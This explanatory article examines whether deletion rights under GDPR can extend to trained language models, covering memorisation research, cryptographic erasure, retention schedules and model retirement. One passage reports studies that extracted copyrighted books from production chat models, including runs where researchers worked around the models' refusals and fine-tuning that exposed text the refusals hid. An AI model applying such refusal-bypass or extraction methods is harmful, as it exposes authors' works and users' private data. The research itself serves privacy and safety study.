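# Can deletion guarantees for stored data extend to trained models?

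## Where a person's data goes when a model is trained on it

Deleting data means removing it so that nobody can read it again. Organisations have mature methods for doing this with files and databases. They either overwrite every copy or encrypt the data from the start and later destroy the key. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A developer sets the weights by running the program over a body of data and adjusting them until the results improve. Training leaves the original data in place, but the data has influenced the weights, and deleting it afterwards does not change them.

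In the European Union people have a legal claim to deletion. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose formal name is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets out a right to erasure, or "right to be forgotten". A person can require a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to erase data about them "without undue delay" on any of six grounds:

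- the controller no longer needs the data for the purpose it had;
- the person withdraws consent, and no other legal ground remains;
- the person objects, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue;
- the controller processed the data unlawfully;
- another law requires erasure;
- the controller collected the data from a child for an online service.

A controller that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers about the erasure request. The right to erasure does not apply where the processing is necessary for free expression, a legal duty or public task, public health, legal claims, or archiving and research that erasure would seriously impair. The article does not mention trained models, and whether model weights can count as personal data is a separate dispute.

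### The path of one record

Suppose a provider runs a chat service with one million users. It stores their conversations and fine-tunes a model on them, meaning it continues training an existing model on this smaller body of text. It then puts the new model into use. One user, who had typed her phone number and a description of an illness into a chat, asks the provider to delete her data.

The user's chats were first stored in the live database, which shows her her own history, and deleting them there takes one command. The provider also copies that database to backups, which persist until they expire or are overwritten. Before the fine-tuning run, engineers exported a training snapshot, a fixed copy of the conversations that was probably cleaned, stripped of account names and split into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Removing the names helps protect her privacy,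 but it may also remove the link the provider would need to find her conversations again. Still, every copy so far is text, and a provider with a good inventory can find each one.

During training, the software saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights, so that engineers can resume after a crash or compare versions. Every checkpoint saved after the model trained on her chats carries their effect, and the last one becomes the deployed model. A provider can withdraw a model it keeps on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports 105,029 downloads of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from a single site in May 2025, well after the model's popularity peaked. People who download a model may train it further, or use its outputs to train a smaller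 one that imitates it. The outputs also end up in documents and logs that nobody keeps a list of.

UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British residents, once emailed the Stanford data scientist James Zou to ask him to remove data he had already used to train a model. Zou told a seminar in 2019 that this was where things got complicated, according to Fortune (2023).

### How training changes the weights

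A language model takes a run of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The weights are the numbers that the program multiplies and adds to arrive at those probabilities. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion of them, and Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion. Training adjusts the weights so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training minimises, the loss, as

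L(θ) = −log ∏ᵢ f_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the training text, and f_θ is the probability the model assigns to a token given the ones before it. The loss is high when the model assigns the real text a low probability, and it would reach zero only if the model gave every token a probability of 1.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight the software works out how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, ∇L. The software then moves every weight a little way in the direction that reduces the loss:

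θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The learning rate η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the model assigns a probability of 2% to the next digit of the user's phone number, the loss on that digit is −ln 0.02, about 3.9. One step might raise the probability to 3% and lower the loss to about 3.5. Nearly all the weights helped produce the prediction, through many layers of arithmetic, so nearly all of them have a slope and move, most by tiny amounts, and no single weight holds the digit.

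Her share of that movement is hard to isolate afterwards. The software averages the gradient over a batch of texts before each step, so her contribution is mixed with other people's. Each step also starts from the weights left by the previous one. Once her chats have shifted θ at all, the software computes every later gradient at a slightly different point, so the later steps differ from the ones it would have taken without her. Even subtracting an exact record of her own step at the end would not produce the model that training without her would have produced. An article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, contrasts this with editing a spreadsheet, since an AI cannot simply "delete row 42."

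### Memorisation and extraction

A text's effect on the weights is mostly general. For example, a person's chats about her illness shift the model slightly towards the way people write about illness. But sometimes the effect is specific enough that the model can reproduce the text.

Around 2020 many researchers thought large language models were unlikely to memorise their training text, because the models predicted it hardly better than new text. For GPT-2 the gap in loss was only about 10%. Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2 had nevertheless memorised some passages. They generated text from the model in bulk, selected 1,800 samples that looked suspiciously probable, and had GPT-2's creators check them against the training data. Of these, 604 were memorised. Thirty-two contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. One sample gave the usernames of six people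 from a chat-room conversation that occurred in exactly one training document. Some of the recovered text had since disappeared from the web pages it came from, so the model had become the main place to find it.

Later work defines the terms more precisely. Memorisation, as defined in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), means that a model's weights hold a piece of training data in some form. Extraction means that the model reproduces that piece in its output. Extraction proves memorisation, because text that a model regenerates must have been in the weights. As *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) puts it, "There is nowhere else it could be." But a model may also have memorised text that nobody has found the right prompt to extract. Because short matches happen by chance, a claim of extraction usually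 requires a match of at least 50 tokens, roughly 37 words.

The most careful measurements come from books, because researchers have the exact text to compare against. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and computed the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of 50 token probabilities, so it is usually tiny. Even a model that assigned 90% probability to each correct token would produce the passage only about once in 200 tries (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%). They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

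By that test, extracted passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in Llama 3.1 70B, and 43% of the book was in passages that the model would return at least half the time. Starting from the words "Mr. and Mrs. D", the model then generated the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. This book was the extreme case. The same model had memorised about 0.6% of Books3 passages on average, and coverage stayed under 2% for most of the 200 books. On books from 2025, which were too new for the training data, only boilerplate and famous quotations crossed the threshold. A model can therefore memorise little on average and still memorise nearly all of one work, and a person asking for erasure is concerned with one particular record.

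Commercial services add filters and extra training to stop such reproduction. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, asked repeatedly for more, and counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. For the same *Harry Potter* book their best runs gave these results:

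| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of requests for more text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 returned the text on a plain request, while the other two did so only after the team worked around their refusals. Most runs on other books recovered 10% or less. A novel published after all four models' training data ended yielded nothing. GPT-4.1 scored low because it refused at the end of the first chapter, so its score is not an upper limit on how much of the book its weights store.

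Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested what such refusals conceal. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of books not used in the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, single passages ran past 460 words, and for some books the matches added up to 85–90% of the text. Cooper rejects the percentages because they count any five-word match, the summaries themselves supply names and phrases, and the team ran no control on books the models could not have seen. In 24 of the 243 pairings of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% although no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row. The objection is sound, and the percentages are not reliable. But Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine,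 and they matter more for deletion because they show that a model can contain a text even when its everyday outputs give no sign of it.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) found that models rarely reproduce memorised text when nobody is trying to extract it. The study checked the outputs of three open models against their complete training data. With ordinary sentences as prompts, at most 0.03% of outputs were copies of training text at least 50 tokens long, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% when the prompt was the opening of a training document. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), on a Portuguese corpus, likewise reports six or fewer matching words in a row for over 99% of the documents it sampled. One of the three models in the first study descended from another, with 30 billion more tokens of training, two-thirds of them from a Danish corpus.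 The extra training only modestly reduced long verbatim reproduction of the original data, so a provider cannot count on later training to remove a text.

Famous books are an imperfect stand-in for the user's chats, because they appear all over the web and her chats appear once. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of repetition directly by inserting synthetic biographies and chat dialogues into training data between 0 and 256 times, then training models of 1 and 8 billion weights. When a biography appeared 16 times, someone who already knew most of it could recover the missing details from one of the larger models almost every time, but someone who knew only the person's name could do so far less often. The chats leaked less. For dialogues repeated 64 times, the best method of matching a personality to one of ten usernames was right 34% of the time, compared with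 10% for guessing. More training data overall weakened memorisation, and larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a text.

Text that Wei and colleagues inserted only in the first quarter of training had faded from the finished model, while text from the last quarter was easier to extract than usual. Fine-tuning data comes last, so if the pattern carries over, the million users' chats would be the most exposed. Consistent with this, *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuned models predicted personal details with much more confidence than the models they started from. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning that changes the weights left the data more exposed to membership inference, a test of whether a given record was in the training set, than methods that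 tune only a prompt.

### What the user may want gone

A user's deletion request could mean several things. She may want her stored record deleted from the database, the backups and the training snapshot. These hold her words as text, and the provider can find that text, delete it and show that it has done so.

She may also want the model to be unable to reproduce what she wrote, so that no prompt brings back her phone number. The provider can confirm by testing that the model still reproduces her text, but it can't confirm that the model is unable to, because the testers may have missed a prompt that works.

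Or she may want her data to have no influence at all, so that the weights are what they would have been had she never used the service. This is a much stronger demand, because her chats may have slightly changed the model's answers about her illness even if it can't recite any of them. If she is one of a million users, the change may be too small for anyone to detect. Other data, such as genomes, leave more behind. Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (2026) points out that a model trained on one person's genome may allow inferences about relatives who never gave a sample.

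It is also hard to trace a model's output to one person's data. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, a 2026 paper on models that write software, compares a model trained on a set of code with a reference model trained without it. The reference model also reproduced much of that code nearly word for word, perhaps because its own training data included similar code or because boilerplate is easy to predict. The provider could therefore find a sentence from the user's chats in its model's output and still not know whether the model learned it from her chats.

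## Erasing stored data by destroying its key

The command that removes the user's chats from the live database may not erase all of their data, because many systems only mark a deleted record as invalid and leave its bytes on the disk. Such records can stay there for an arbitrarily long time, according to *The Many Faces of Data Deletion* (Marco-Pérez, Pérez and colleagues, 2026).

Overwriting data is the older way to erase it, but it is poorly suited to current hardware. A flash drive spreads new data across spare cells that the user cannot address, so overwriting may leave the old data in place. A company that rents cloud storage cannot reach the physical drives. Google overwrote its drives for nearly two decades, then announced that it would move to cryptographic erasure from November 2025. *The future of media sanitization at Google* (Pescitelli, 2025) attributes the change to the size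 and complexity of modern drives.

Cryptographic erasure means encrypting data before storing it and later destroying every copy of the key. Dan Boneh and Richard Lipton were among the first to propose it, for backups whose copies were too scattered for anyone to overwrite them all.

### From a chat to an unreadable backup

Encryption combines a readable text, the plaintext, with a key, a short string of random bits. The result is ciphertext, which looks like random data to anyone without the key. The chat provider could use it as follows:

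1. When the user opens her account, the provider generates a random data key for her, 256 bits (32 bytes) long.
2. The software encrypts each of her chats with this key before writing it to the database. Backups copy the database, so they contain the same ciphertext.
3. The provider encrypts the data key itself with a master key, a step known as wrapping. The master key stays inside a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without releasing them.
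4. To display her history, the service sends the wrapped data key to the module, gets the data key back, decrypts the chats in memory and then discards both the key and the text.
5. When she asks for deletion, the provider destroys her data key. Her chats become unreadable in the database and in every backup at once, including backups that nobody can easily reach.

The data keys of a million users take up 32 megabytes, so the provider has to control a small collection of keys rather than find every copy of a large, scattered collection of data.

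The last step is harder if the backups also contain the table of wrapped data keys, because the user's wrapped key survives in them and the master key can still unwrap it. The provider can keep that table out of long-lived backups, or it can generate a new master key, rewrap the data keys of the other 999,999 users and destroy the old master key, without touching the chats. With either option, the provider needs spare copies of the table, because losing it would make everyone's chats unreadable, but each spare copy is one more thing to destroy.

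### What the ciphertext gives away

Cryptographers define the guarantee through a game. An attacker chooses two texts of equal length. A referee picks one at random, encrypts it with a secret key and hands over the ciphertext, and the attacker guesses which text it contains. The attacker's advantage is

Adv = |Pr[the guess is right] − ½|

An attacker who guesses blindly has an advantage of zero. The cipher is secure in this sense if every attacker with bounded computing power has a negligible advantage. Stronger versions of the game also let the attacker get other texts encrypted and decrypted under the same key. With a secure cipher, even someone who already suspected that the user's chat was one of two messages could not tell which. The ciphertext still shows roughly how long the chat was, and the database may hold unencrypted details beside it, such as an account number or a date.

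The limit on computing power matters because an attacker could in principle try every key until readable text appeared. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. The guarantee also assumes that no faster attack exists, which nobody has proved for any cipher in common use.

### Conditions for erasure

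The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises federal agencies on removing data from storage in its Special Publication 800-88. The current second revision, NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), replaced a 2014 version in September 2025. It classes cryptographic erasure as a "purge" technique, one that makes recovery infeasible even with the most advanced laboratory methods but leaves the device usable. NIST's *CE* glossary entry gives both an older US government definition, which covers only the key that encrypts the data, and the new one, which covers any key that keeps the data confidential. Under the new definition, destroying a wrapping key can also count as cryptographic erasure.

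In its public draft of July 2025, NIST ruled out erasing data by destroying its key if someone had switched on encryption after sensitive data reached the device, or if nobody knew whether that had happened. According to a summary by BitRaser, a vendor of erasure software, the final text keeps the principle that unencrypted data needs some other treatment. In the chat service, plaintext could be in a search index, an error log or a file that an analyst exported, and destroying the key would not erase it.

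Every copy of the key must also be destroyed, along with any wrapping keys and any keys from which the software derives others. In the draft, NIST warned against relying on the method where keys had been backed up or deposited with a third party, unless the organisation was highly confident about how and where those copies were kept. The final revision clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable.

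*Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability* (Hao, Clarke and Zorzo, 2014) reviews where people have tried to keep keys. Storing the key on the same disk as the ciphertext can make matters worse, because an attacker then needs to recover only 16 overwritten bytes to decrypt everything. Deriving the key from a password leaves perhaps 20 to 30 bits to guess, at most about a billion possibilities. A system called Vanish scattered pieces of each key across a peer-to-peer network so that they would disappear as computers left. Other researchers then showed that an attacker could crawl the network and collect the pieces before they disappeared. Hao and colleagues preferred tamper-resistant hardware, but accepted that a determined attacker might extract secrets even from that.

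Finally, the cipher has to stay unbroken for as long as anyone holds the ciphertext. The final revision calls for at least 128 bits of security, according to BitRaser's summary, but a thief can copy ciphertext today and wait for better attacks. A large quantum computer would roughly halve the effective length of a data key, which would still leave a 256-bit key with a comfortable margin. But it would break the public-key methods in wide use today, which some systems use to wrap their data keys.

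In the draft, NIST also preferred erasing a whole device to erasing part of it, because data may have spilled outside the part meant to be erased. It accepted that partial erasure is possible when each portion has its own key, for example when one customer leaves a shared drive. Giving each user a key extends this approach, but it works only as well as the provider tracks where each user's data went.

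### What a user can check

A system usually answers a deletion request with only success or failure, and the user has to believe it. Hao and colleagues call this a "one-bit return", and they designed a chip that gives the user more than that.

The chip generates a secret number d for the user and publishes Q = d·G, where G is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. Computing Q from d is easy, but there is no known practical way to compute d from Q on today's computers. To encrypt a message, the chip generates a fresh random number u, derives a one-time key from u·Q, and stores u·G with the ciphertext. Because d·(u·G) equals u·Q, the chip can recompute the one-time key as long as it still has d.

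The user can audit any ciphertext. The chip reveals d·(u·G) for that message, with a zero-knowledge proof that it used the right d, which doesn't disclose d. Her computer then derives the one-time key and checks that the chip encrypted her text correctly, with no hidden block that would let the manufacturer read it. The computer must discard that key afterwards, or the audited message will still be readable after d is destroyed.

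When the user asks for deletion, the chip overwrites the private key d and returns a signed statement containing the word "Delete" and the public key Q. If d later turns up, anyone can multiply it by the public base point G, check that the result equals Q, and use the statement as evidence that the manufacturer broke its promise. Hao and colleagues built a prototype on a smart card with 80 kilobytes of permanent storage. It could hold about 650 key pairs and took 835 milliseconds to generate one.

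The signed statement can expose a failed deletion but cannot prove a successful one. If someone copied d and keeps the copy secret, the user won't find out. The statement also contains Q, from which a future quantum computer could calculate d. That would unlock the old ciphertext and make an honest manufacturer appear not to have deleted d. Finally, the statement covers only the key. A chat provider has to read the user's messages as plaintext to answer them, so it could have copied them.

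Copying digital data leaves the original unchanged, so no message from the provider can rule out a second copy. Bartusek, Khurana and Poremba avoid this problem by encoding the data in quantum states. In their schemes, anyone can verify the deletion certificate, and a valid one means the server can't recover the data even with unlimited time. Ordinary databases don't store quantum states, so the chat provider's users can't have this assurance.

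Dividing control of the key reduces the trust that the user must place in any one organisation. Shamir secret sharing, the standard method, hides the key k in a polynomial. For a scheme in which any three of five custodians can recover the key, the polynomial is

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x²

with random a₁ and a₂, and custodian number i receives f(i). Three values determine the curve and so reveal k = f(0), while two values are compatible with every possible key. Erasure therefore succeeds once three custodians have destroyed their shares, even if the other two refuse. It fails if three keep theirs or pool them beforehand. Unless the custodians decrypt jointly, there is also a moment at which the service that reads the chats holds the whole key.

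Custodians can periodically replace their shares with new ones, so that shares stolen at different times cannot be combined. Aikebaier (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of erasure on public blockchains, models an attacker who bribes or coerces custodians and collects leaks from their hardware. The resulting limit on the attacker's success weakens with each replacement, because every new period gives the attacker another opportunity. If an attacker had at most a 0.01% chance of compromising three custodians in any one period, the risk over 1,000 periods could reach 10%. Aikebaier also proves that delay alone cannot provide erasure, because anyone who kept a copy of time-locked ciphertext can open it once the lock expires.

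### Ciphertext under data protection law

Blockchains have forced European regulators to address key destruction directly. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers copy and to which participants can normally only add, so a controller often cannot delete the ciphertext. On 7 July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*. In them, the EDPB accepts that deleting the key makes encrypted data unintelligible, but only if the key has not already leaked, and only until someone breaks the cipher or decryption techniques advance far enough.

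The Board also states that encrypted personal data is still personal data, and it does not say that destroying the key changes this. When a person requests erasure, the controller must make whatever remains on the chain effectively anonymous. That means the remaining data must not identify her directly, and the controller must erase any outside data that could identify her by means someone is reasonably likely to use. Because this is hard, the Board advises against putting encrypted personal data on a blockchain at all. It also rejects technical impossibility as an excuse for not complying.

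The EDPB is more confident about cryptographic commitments, short values that let someone prove later that a particular text existed. If a commitment is "perfectly hiding", nobody can recover or even recognise the original text once the controller deletes it and the random value used to make the commitment. Such a commitment is compatible with every possible text, so computing power does not help an attacker, whereas an attacker could in principle decrypt a ciphertext with a short key by trying every key.

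It is still unsettled whether ciphertext counts as anonymous once its key has been destroyed. The law firm Slaughter and May criticised the final guidelines for not explaining when encryption amounts to anonymisation, particularly after the EU Court of Justice decided *EDPS v Single Resolution Board*. In that 2025 case, the court accepted that coded data may be personal for an organisation that can link it to people but not for a recipient that cannot. By analogy, ciphertext that nobody can decrypt would not be personal data for anyone. The EDPB's warnings about ageing ciphers are a reason not to rely on this argument for records that last indefinitely. Aikebaier proves that a strong enough form of key destruction satisfies a mathematical version of the EDPB's standard, and applies the EDPB's 2026 anonymisation tests to what stays on the ledger. But regulators need not adopt that mathematical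 version, which is Aikebaier's own.

The chat provider is in a better position than a blockchain user because it controls its database and backups and can also delete the ciphertext. Destroying the key protects the user's chats while any backup remains. Once the last backup expires, a broken cipher would matter only if someone had already copied the ciphertext.

### Where the guarantee stops

Training needs plaintext, so the software obtains the user's data key, decrypts her chats and trains on the text. It can then discard the plaintext, but it keeps the updated weights, which are not encrypted under her key. The deployed model therefore works the same way after the provider destroys the key.

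If she asks for deletion before a training run begins, destroying her key can keep her chats out of the run if the training snapshot stores them under her own key and the software decrypts them only as it reads them. Her chats would remain readable in a snapshot stored in plaintext or under one key for the whole dataset. Separate keys are inconvenient because a batch of 1,000 chats from different people would need 1,000 keys.

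The provider can also encrypt its saved checkpoints, but one key ordinarily covers a whole checkpoint. Destroying that key would erase what the model had learned from all one million users. Each user could have a separate key only if training had kept their contribution in a separate part of the weights.

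## Retention periods for data and for models

A provider can also set a retention period, after which it deletes a given type of data without waiting for a request. Under the GDPR's principle of storage limitation, a controller may keep personal data only as long as the purpose for which it holds them requires. It must also tell people how long that is or how it decides.

### How a schedule deletes data

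A retention schedule lists each type of data with the reason for keeping it, the event that starts the retention period and the length of that period. The chat provider might keep error logs for 30 days after writing them, and billing records for as long as tax law requires. A nightly program compares each record's date with the schedule and deletes overdue records. It can check only records that have a type and a date and are stored in a system it can access, so it will miss stray copies.

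When a user deletes something from a Google account, it disappears from view at once, but Google generally takes about two months to clear it from storage. That period often includes up to a month in which Google can reverse an accidental deletion. Encrypted backups can hold the data for up to six months, and outages or software faults can cause further delay.

Deleted data stays in backups for a while because a backup is a copy of a whole system at one moment, and it is useful only if it remains intact. After a ransomware attack, an organisation needs a copy that the attacker could not alter. Removing one user's chats would mean opening the backup, changing it and writing it again, so many organisations wait for it to expire. If a chat provider makes a backup every night and keeps each one for 30 days, a chat deleted on 1 March remains in the 28 February backup until 30 March.

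Restoring a backup can also bring back a deleted chat. If the database fails on 10 March and engineers restore a 28 February backup that still contains the chat, the chat returns to the live service. The provider therefore needs a separate list of deletions to repeat after any restoration, and that list should identify the chats without including their contents.

### The European inquiry into erasure

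The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) reports how well controllers handle erasure. Thirty-two data protection authorities sent a common questionnaire, which each could adapt, to controllers of their choice during 2025. Nine opened or continued formal investigations, and the other 23 only gathered facts. Together they contacted 7,943 controllers and received 764 answers.

Fewer than one in ten of the controllers contacted replied, mostly because four authorities wrote to very large numbers of controllers and heard back from between 0.6% and 14% of them. The EDPB suggests reasons for not replying that include having no procedure for erasure requests and fearing investigation. The controllers that replied were therefore probably better prepared than the rest, yet almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance only as "average". More than half of those that replied were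 public bodies, and most had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, so the results are weak evidence about a chat service with a million users.

A few authorities reported that controllers, especially small ones, struggled to set retention periods. One controller took the longest period that applied to any of its activities and used it for all of them. Others had no procedure for deciding whether they still needed data that someone had asked them to erase, and left the decision to individual staff.

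Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many controllers left backups out of erasure requests by default and gave no justification. Some relied on new backups overwriting old ones, after periods that varied widely even within one organisation. One authority found controllers that deleted data in increments over long periods, and it was unsure whether this counted as erasure "without undue delay". The EDPB may issue guidance on what those words mean for backups. It accepts that editing a backup is sometimes unwise, but in those cases it expects controllers to track erasure requests and apply them to any system they restore. Some controllers edited backups safely by replacing the person's details with random characters.

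Many controllers anonymised data instead of deleting it, often because they wanted to keep it for statistics. This can be lawful, because the GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data. But some controllers had only replaced names with codes (pseudonymisation) or masked part of each record, and the EDPB considers neither to be deletion. Some large organisations used weak masking, while some mid-sized ones used strong methods.

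Weak anonymisation is a particular problem for training data. Even if a code replaces the account name on a chat, the text may still contain the user's phone number and a description of her illness, and a model can memorise both.

### What the chat services promise

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* give retention periods for three of the largest chat services. Meta explains how to delete all chats with its assistant but gives no deadline for erasing them from its systems. It decides how long to keep data "on a case-by-case basis", according to the copy of its privacy policy on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

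| Service | If the user does not delete a chat | If the user deletes it | What the company may keep longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | No time limit | Erasure within 30 days | Chats already de-identified and separated from the account; data needed for security or legal duties |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Up to 5 years in training pipelines, de-identified, if the user allows training | Erasure within 30 days | Chats flagged for breaking the rules, up to 2 years; feedback, 5 years |
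| Gemini (Google) | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the user turns off "Keep Activity" | About 2 months, then up to 6 months in backups under Google's general policy | Chats that human reviewers have read, up to 3 years |
| Meta AI (Meta) | No fixed period | No stated deadline | Decided case by case |

Deleting a chat may also leave related data behind. For example, if a ChatGPT user saves a file to their library, it stays there after they delete the chat in which they used it.

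All four companies train on users' chats, with different controls. Google trains on Gemini chats while Keep Activity is on, and turning it off keeps future chats out of training unless the user sends feedback. OpenAI lets users opt out, and it does not train on temporary chats while they remain temporary, according to its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*. In 2025, Anthropic started asking consumer users whether it could train on their chats. According to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), it extended retention to five years for those who agreed and kept it at 30 days for those who declined. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* adds that even if a user declines, chats that Anthropic flags for safety review may help train the models its safeguards team uses.

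Meta's personal agent, Muse, allows training on interactions by default, but users can switch this off (Fried, *Meta's new motto*, 2026). Meta also plans an option that would hide Muse users' data even from the company, which would keep it out of training. In 2024, by contrast, Meta let only users in Brazil and Europe opt out of training (Axios, *Meta's AI feasts on user data*, 2024).

Anthropic is the most explicit about models already trained on a deleted chat. It promises not to train future models on the chat, but says the data stays in training runs already in progress and in finished models. In 2024 Meta also promised only to leave deleted content out of future training. OpenAI's retention page does not mention trained models. Google's promise for Gemini applies to chats a user has after turning Keep Activity off.

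Even a promise about future training depends on the provider being able to find the user's chats, which is harder once it has removed the account names. OpenAI's 30-day deadline for deleting chats does not apply to those it has already separated from an account, and Google says it keeps reviewed chats after a user deletes her activity because they are not linked to her account.

### A court order that suspended deletion

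A provider can follow its retention periods only while the law allows it to. In 2025, the New York Times and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI over copyright persuaded a US court to order the company to preserve users' conversations as possible evidence.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as customers of OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. OpenAI had to retain even chats that users had deleted, which it would normally have erased within 30 days. It stored them in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reported that the company had been preserving temporary chats as well.

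The order did not affect API customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or the answers. Cryptographic erasure would not have given the same protection, because a court that can order a company to keep its data can also order it to keep the encryption keys.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. The following month it said it would continue to store a limited set of data from April to September 2025, which the Times still wanted it to keep. It no longer had to retain conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The order did not change users' training settings. OpenAI could therefore still hold the deleted chats of a user who had opted out of training, even though it had never trained a model on them.

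### Giving a model an expiry date

A provider can apply a retention period to a model as well. Suppose the chat provider fine-tunes a new model every year. Each time, it starts from the same base model, which was not trained on any chats, and uses a snapshot of the chats then in its database. If a user deletes her chats, they are missing from the next snapshot, so the next model is not trained on them. When the provider retires the old model and deletes its weights, it no longer has a model that her chats influenced, and it has not had to find her contribution among the weights.

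The drawback is the delay, and a request made the day after a snapshot shows it at its longest:

- On 1 March 2027 the provider takes a snapshot that includes her chats.
- On 2 March she asks for deletion.
- On 1 June, after three months of training and testing, the provider releases the new model.
- On 1 June 2028, after twelve months of service, it retires that model and deletes the weights.

If the provider erases stored chats within 30 days and keeps backups for another 30, the last copy of her text is gone by early May 2027. Her influence on the weights lasts until June 2028, fifteen months after the request. In general the remaining time is

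T = L + S − a

where L is the time from snapshot to release, S is the time the model stays in service, and a is the time that has passed between the snapshot and the request. Here L is 3 months, S is 12 months and a is one day.

A user who requests deletion just before the next yearly snapshot waits three months, because the provider retires the old model when its successor arrives. For requests spread evenly over the year, the average wait is nine months. If the provider took a snapshot every six months and kept each model in service for six, the wait would fall to between three and nine months, but the provider would pay for twice as many training runs. It could also exclude chats less than 90 days old from training, so that a chat deleted within that time would never influence a model.

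When nobody asks for deletion, the retention periods for data and models add up. If the provider keeps its training copies for five years, a snapshot taken on the last day could still include the user's chat. The chat would then influence the resulting model for another fifteen months, making the total six and a quarter years.

The GDPR normally gives a controller one month to act on an erasure request, which can be extended by two more. Lawyers dispute whether this duty covers model weights. If it does, a fifteen-month wait would miss even the extended deadline by a year.

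### How influence can outlast the model

Retiring a model usually means that the company stops offering it, and the company may keep the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Such a commitment benefits research, but it means that retiring a model can't remove the influence of a user's data. A provider that relies on retirement for deletion has to delete the weights, including checkpoints and backups. If it keeps the old model and goes back to it when the new one has problems, the user's influence returns, much as a deleted chat returns from a restored backup.

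The new model must also start from weights that were not trained on her data. Developers can save money by continuing to train the previous model, but the new model then starts with whatever the previous one learned, and further training may not remove it.

A user's data can also reach a new model through the old model's answers. Stored conversations include the assistant's replies, so if the old model once gave a user's phone number to a stranger, the number stays in the stranger's chat after the user deletes her account, and the next snapshot will include it. Developers also train new models on text that older ones generated for the purpose, which can carry information forward in the same way. Filtering the old model's output for personal details reduces this risk, but a filter will miss some of them.

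Finally, a chat provider may train several models on the same chats. Besides the main model, it might train a small model to detect abuse and another to rank possible answers, and both could stay in use for years after the main model is gone. Each would need its own entry in the retention schedule, with the date of its snapshot and its planned deletion date.

### Why published weights never expire

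Retiring a model works only while the provider controls every copy of the weights, and a provider that publishes the weights loses that control. Downloaded copies continue to work after the provider takes down its download page. A licence could require people to delete old versions, but the provider has no practical way to check that they have. For a published model, S in the formula above therefore has no upper limit.

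For such a model, the provider can act only before publication, by leaving out any data it might later have to remove. Meta makes some of its models available through an open platform, and it also uses people's conversations with its assistant to improve its AI. A company can safely do both if it keeps the conversations out of the models it publishes. Otherwise, a user who deletes her chats even a day after publication is too late to have their influence removed from every copy.

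## What it would mean for a model to forget

Nobody can identify which part of a model's weights came from one person's chats, so researchers define forgetting by comparison with a model that was never trained on them. They divide the training data into a forget set, here the user's chats, and a retain set, which is everything else. The retrained reference is the model the provider would get by training from scratch only on the retain set. A model has forgotten the chats if it is similar enough to this reference. Definitions differ in how similar the two must be, and in whether they cover only the model or the whole service.

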